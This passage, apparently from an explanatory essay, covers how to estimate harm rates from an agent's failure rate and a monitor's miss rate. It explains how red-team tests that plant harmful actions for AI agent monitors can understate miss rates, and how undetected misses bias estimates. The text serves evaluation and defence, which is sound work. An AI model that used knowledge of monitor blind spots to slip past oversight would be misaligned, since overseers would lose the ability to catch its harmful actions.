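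With field data, measuring the two factors in the formula separately is no quicker than measuring the harm rate directly. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 trips and the monitor misses 1% of failures, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. Engineers need about 300,000 trips without harm to show directly that harm is rarer than this. They also need about 300,000 trips to collect 300 failures for estimating the miss rate. If the monitor catches all 300, those trips are also free of harm, so both methods rest on the same evidence.

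Testing is faster when engineers produce failures on purpose. Terrosi and colleagues had thousands of simulated crashes, and the runway researchers could put dirt on the lens whenever they liked. Developers of AI agents can plant harmful actions in a test environment and count how many the monitor detects. Such tests can reach 300 failures in a day, but they measure the miss rate only for failures that engineers thought of or that the simulator produced. If real failures are harder to detect, the measured miss rate will be too low.

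Field failures have the same limits as calibration data. A set of 300 failures in dry weather provides little evidence about rain, and 300 failures from one faulty camera are not independent tests.

Engineers can also underestimate a monitor's miss rate because some misses are never discovered. If a monitor for an AI agent catches 300 failures and misses 30, but people discover only 3 of those 30, the miss rate appears to be 1% when it is actually 9%. Developers can correct for this by having people review a random sample of the runs in which the monitor raised no alarm. This takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of the failures, reviewers have to read about 10,000 runs, on average, to find one miss.
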